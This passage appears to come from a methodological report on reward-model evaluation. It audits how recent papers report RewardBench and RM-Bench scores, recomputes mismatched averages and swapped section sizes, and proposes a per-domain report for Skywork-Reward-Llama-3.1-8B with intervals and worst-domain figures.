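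Any overlap would also affect other models. Duan and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* all trained reward models on some version of the Skywork preference collection in 2026.

7. What happened when someone used the model?

The best evidence comes from tests with the same kind of policy, training method and prompts that the developer plans to use. The Skywork model's Arena result is relevant to a chatbot trained with DPO, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would select programs in best-of-N sampling. A developer could easily test that on problems with known solutions.

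### How papers from 2025 and 2026 report scores

Most of the papers below report domain scores alongside the average, which makes an audit possible. None of their main accuracy tables includes intervals or a separate figure for the worst domain.

| Paper | Scores by domain | What a reader has to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Domain sizes are in another table |
| Lai and colleagues (2026) | No, one total per benchmark | RewardBench 2 appears as pairs |
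| Duan and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Some policy averages don't match their parts |
| *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) | Yes | No Ties, and smaller test sets |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) | Yes | Two section sizes are swapped |

*Beyond Rubrics* tests a method that writes reusable evaluation instructions for each domain. The researchers left out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 and set aside 100 prompts from each of the other five domains to develop those instructions. That left 395 prompts for Focus but only 60 for precise instruction following, although the two domains count equally in the average. Changing one verdict on precise instruction following therefore moves the average by 0.33 points, but changing one on Focus moves it by only 0.05. The researchers averaged three runs, which reduces the noise in the judge's verdicts but can't make up for the small number of prompts.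 A score near 50% on 60 prompts has a margin of error of almost 13 points.

Lai and colleagues report scores as high as 93.4 on RewardBench 2, while the best average in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1. These scores are not comparable because Lai and colleagues describe their tests as pairwise. Each item in their benchmark has two answers, so guessing earns 50%.

Models that appear in both formats provide a check, using the earlier limits of $3p - 2$ and $p$ for a pairwise accuracy of $p$:

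| Model | Pairs, from Lai and colleagues | Expected range for best of 4 | Published best of 4, without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | 70.3 to 90.1 | 79.2 (Malik and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 48.1 to 82.7 | 57.0 (*Beyond Rubrics*) |
| RRM-32B | 88.5 | 65.5 to 88.5 | 60.2 (*Beyond Rubrics*) |

The first two models' scores fall within their ranges, but RRM-32B scores about five points below its range, so the format can't account for its whole drop. *Beyond Rubrics* used the same prompt for all judges instead of the one each model's developers had used, which may have hurt RRM-32B. The two papers may also weight the domains differently. Anyone who compared the 88.5 with best-of-4 scores from another paper would greatly overrate the model.

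**Swapped section sizes.** *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* introduces STEP-GRM, a generative reward model whose training also rewards sound intermediate judgments. Its appendix lists RewardBench's sections as 350 pairs for Chat, 456 for Chat-Hard, 1,431 for Safety and 740 for Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues instead give 358 for Chat, 740 for Safety and 1,431 for Reasoning. The STEP-GRM paper's overall scores are unweighted means of the four section scores, so swapping the Safety and Reasoning sizes doesn't affect them.

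The swap does affect anyone who uses those sizes for a different calculation. RubricARM-Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the comparison, scores 59.3 on Safety and 82.2 on Reasoning. Its per-pair average is 77.4 with the correct sizes and 72.0 with the swapped ones. The larger STEP-GRM model's lead over it would grow from 8.4 points to 14.8.

RM-Bench's difficulty levels differ in which answer has the more attractive style, but the same appendix describes them as differing in how subtle the error is. A reader who relied on that description would take a low Hard score to mean that the reward model misses small mistakes, when the score may come from a preference for long, formatted answers.

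The paper's domain scores also support a stronger claim than its headline average does. The larger STEP-GRM model has the highest average over the two benchmarks, at 81.5, against 80.6 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Its weakest domain is code on RM-Bench, where it scores 64.2 and the Skywork model scores 53.2. Among the models in the table with published domain scores, the STEP-GRM model's lowest domain score is the highest, by 0.4 points.

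Duan and colleagues used their improved version of the Skywork model to train two policies with PPO, then tested each on eight benchmarks. They report that the average rose from 62.83 to 74.98 for the first policy and from 55.68 to 62.25 for the second. At least one of these averages doesn't match the benchmark scores in its columns.

The scores after training match the eight published results, but the starting scores don't. The eight results for the untrained policies average 67.5 and 62.1. One possible explanation is that the starting averages include another benchmark that the table doesn't show. On the eight published benchmarks, the gains are much smaller:

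| Policy | Reported gain | Gain from the eight results | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.2 | 7.5 | TriviaQA, +39.4 | Hellaswag, −2.6 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 6.6 | 0.2 | IFEval, +7.5 | Hellaswag, −11.8 |

About two thirds of the first policy's remaining gain comes from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The second policy's gains on five benchmarks barely offset its losses on three, including a drop of almost 12 points on Hellaswag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Recomputing the average from its parts takes a few minutes and changes the conclusion about the second policy.

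### A model report

A report on the Skywork model could look like the table below. It uses RewardBench 2 as the main test and adds RM-Bench results for code and for the Hard comparisons, which RewardBench 2 doesn't cover.

| Domain | Accuracy (%) | Prompts | 95% interval | Guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9 | 475 | 66–74 | 25 | Not measured |
| Precise instruction following | 42.5 | 160 | 35–50 | 25 | Near 100 |
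| Math | 62.8 | 183 | 56–70 | 25 | Near 100 |
| Safety, declining only | 93.3 | 450 | 91–95 | 25 | Not measured |
| Focus | 96.2 | 495 | 94–98 | 25 | Not measured |
| Ties | 74.1 | 102 | About 65–82 | Run random scores | Not measured |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 54.5 | 228 | 48–61 | 50 | Near 100 |
| Code, Hard only (RM-Bench) | 30.7 | 228 | 25–37 | 50 | Near 100 |
| Math, Hard only (RM-Bench) | 28.4 | 529 | 25–32 | 50 | Near 100 |

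The RewardBench 2 intervals use the Wilson formula, which for Ties means treating a special score as an ordinary accuracy. The RM-Bench intervals count each prompt once, which is a cautious assumption. A ceiling near 100 means that programs, known solutions or manual checks support the labels. For RM-Bench, that ceiling also depends on GPT-4o not having made any correct answers wrong when it shortened them.

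A few lines below the table should cover what the numbers leave out:

- Version: both papers use the name Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, without a version number.
- Average: 73.1 on RewardBench 2, with a margin of 2.4 points and equal weights for its six domains.
- Worst domain on RewardBench 2: precise instruction following, at 42.5%.
- Overlap with training data: not checked.
- Evidence from use: one policy trained with DPO, with no measurable change in human votes.

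In tests from 2024 and 2025, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked the right answer first more than nine times in ten when the task was to decline a request or stay on topic. Its accuracy was close to chance when it compared programs written by language models, and it was usually wrong when the incorrect program had the more attractive style.
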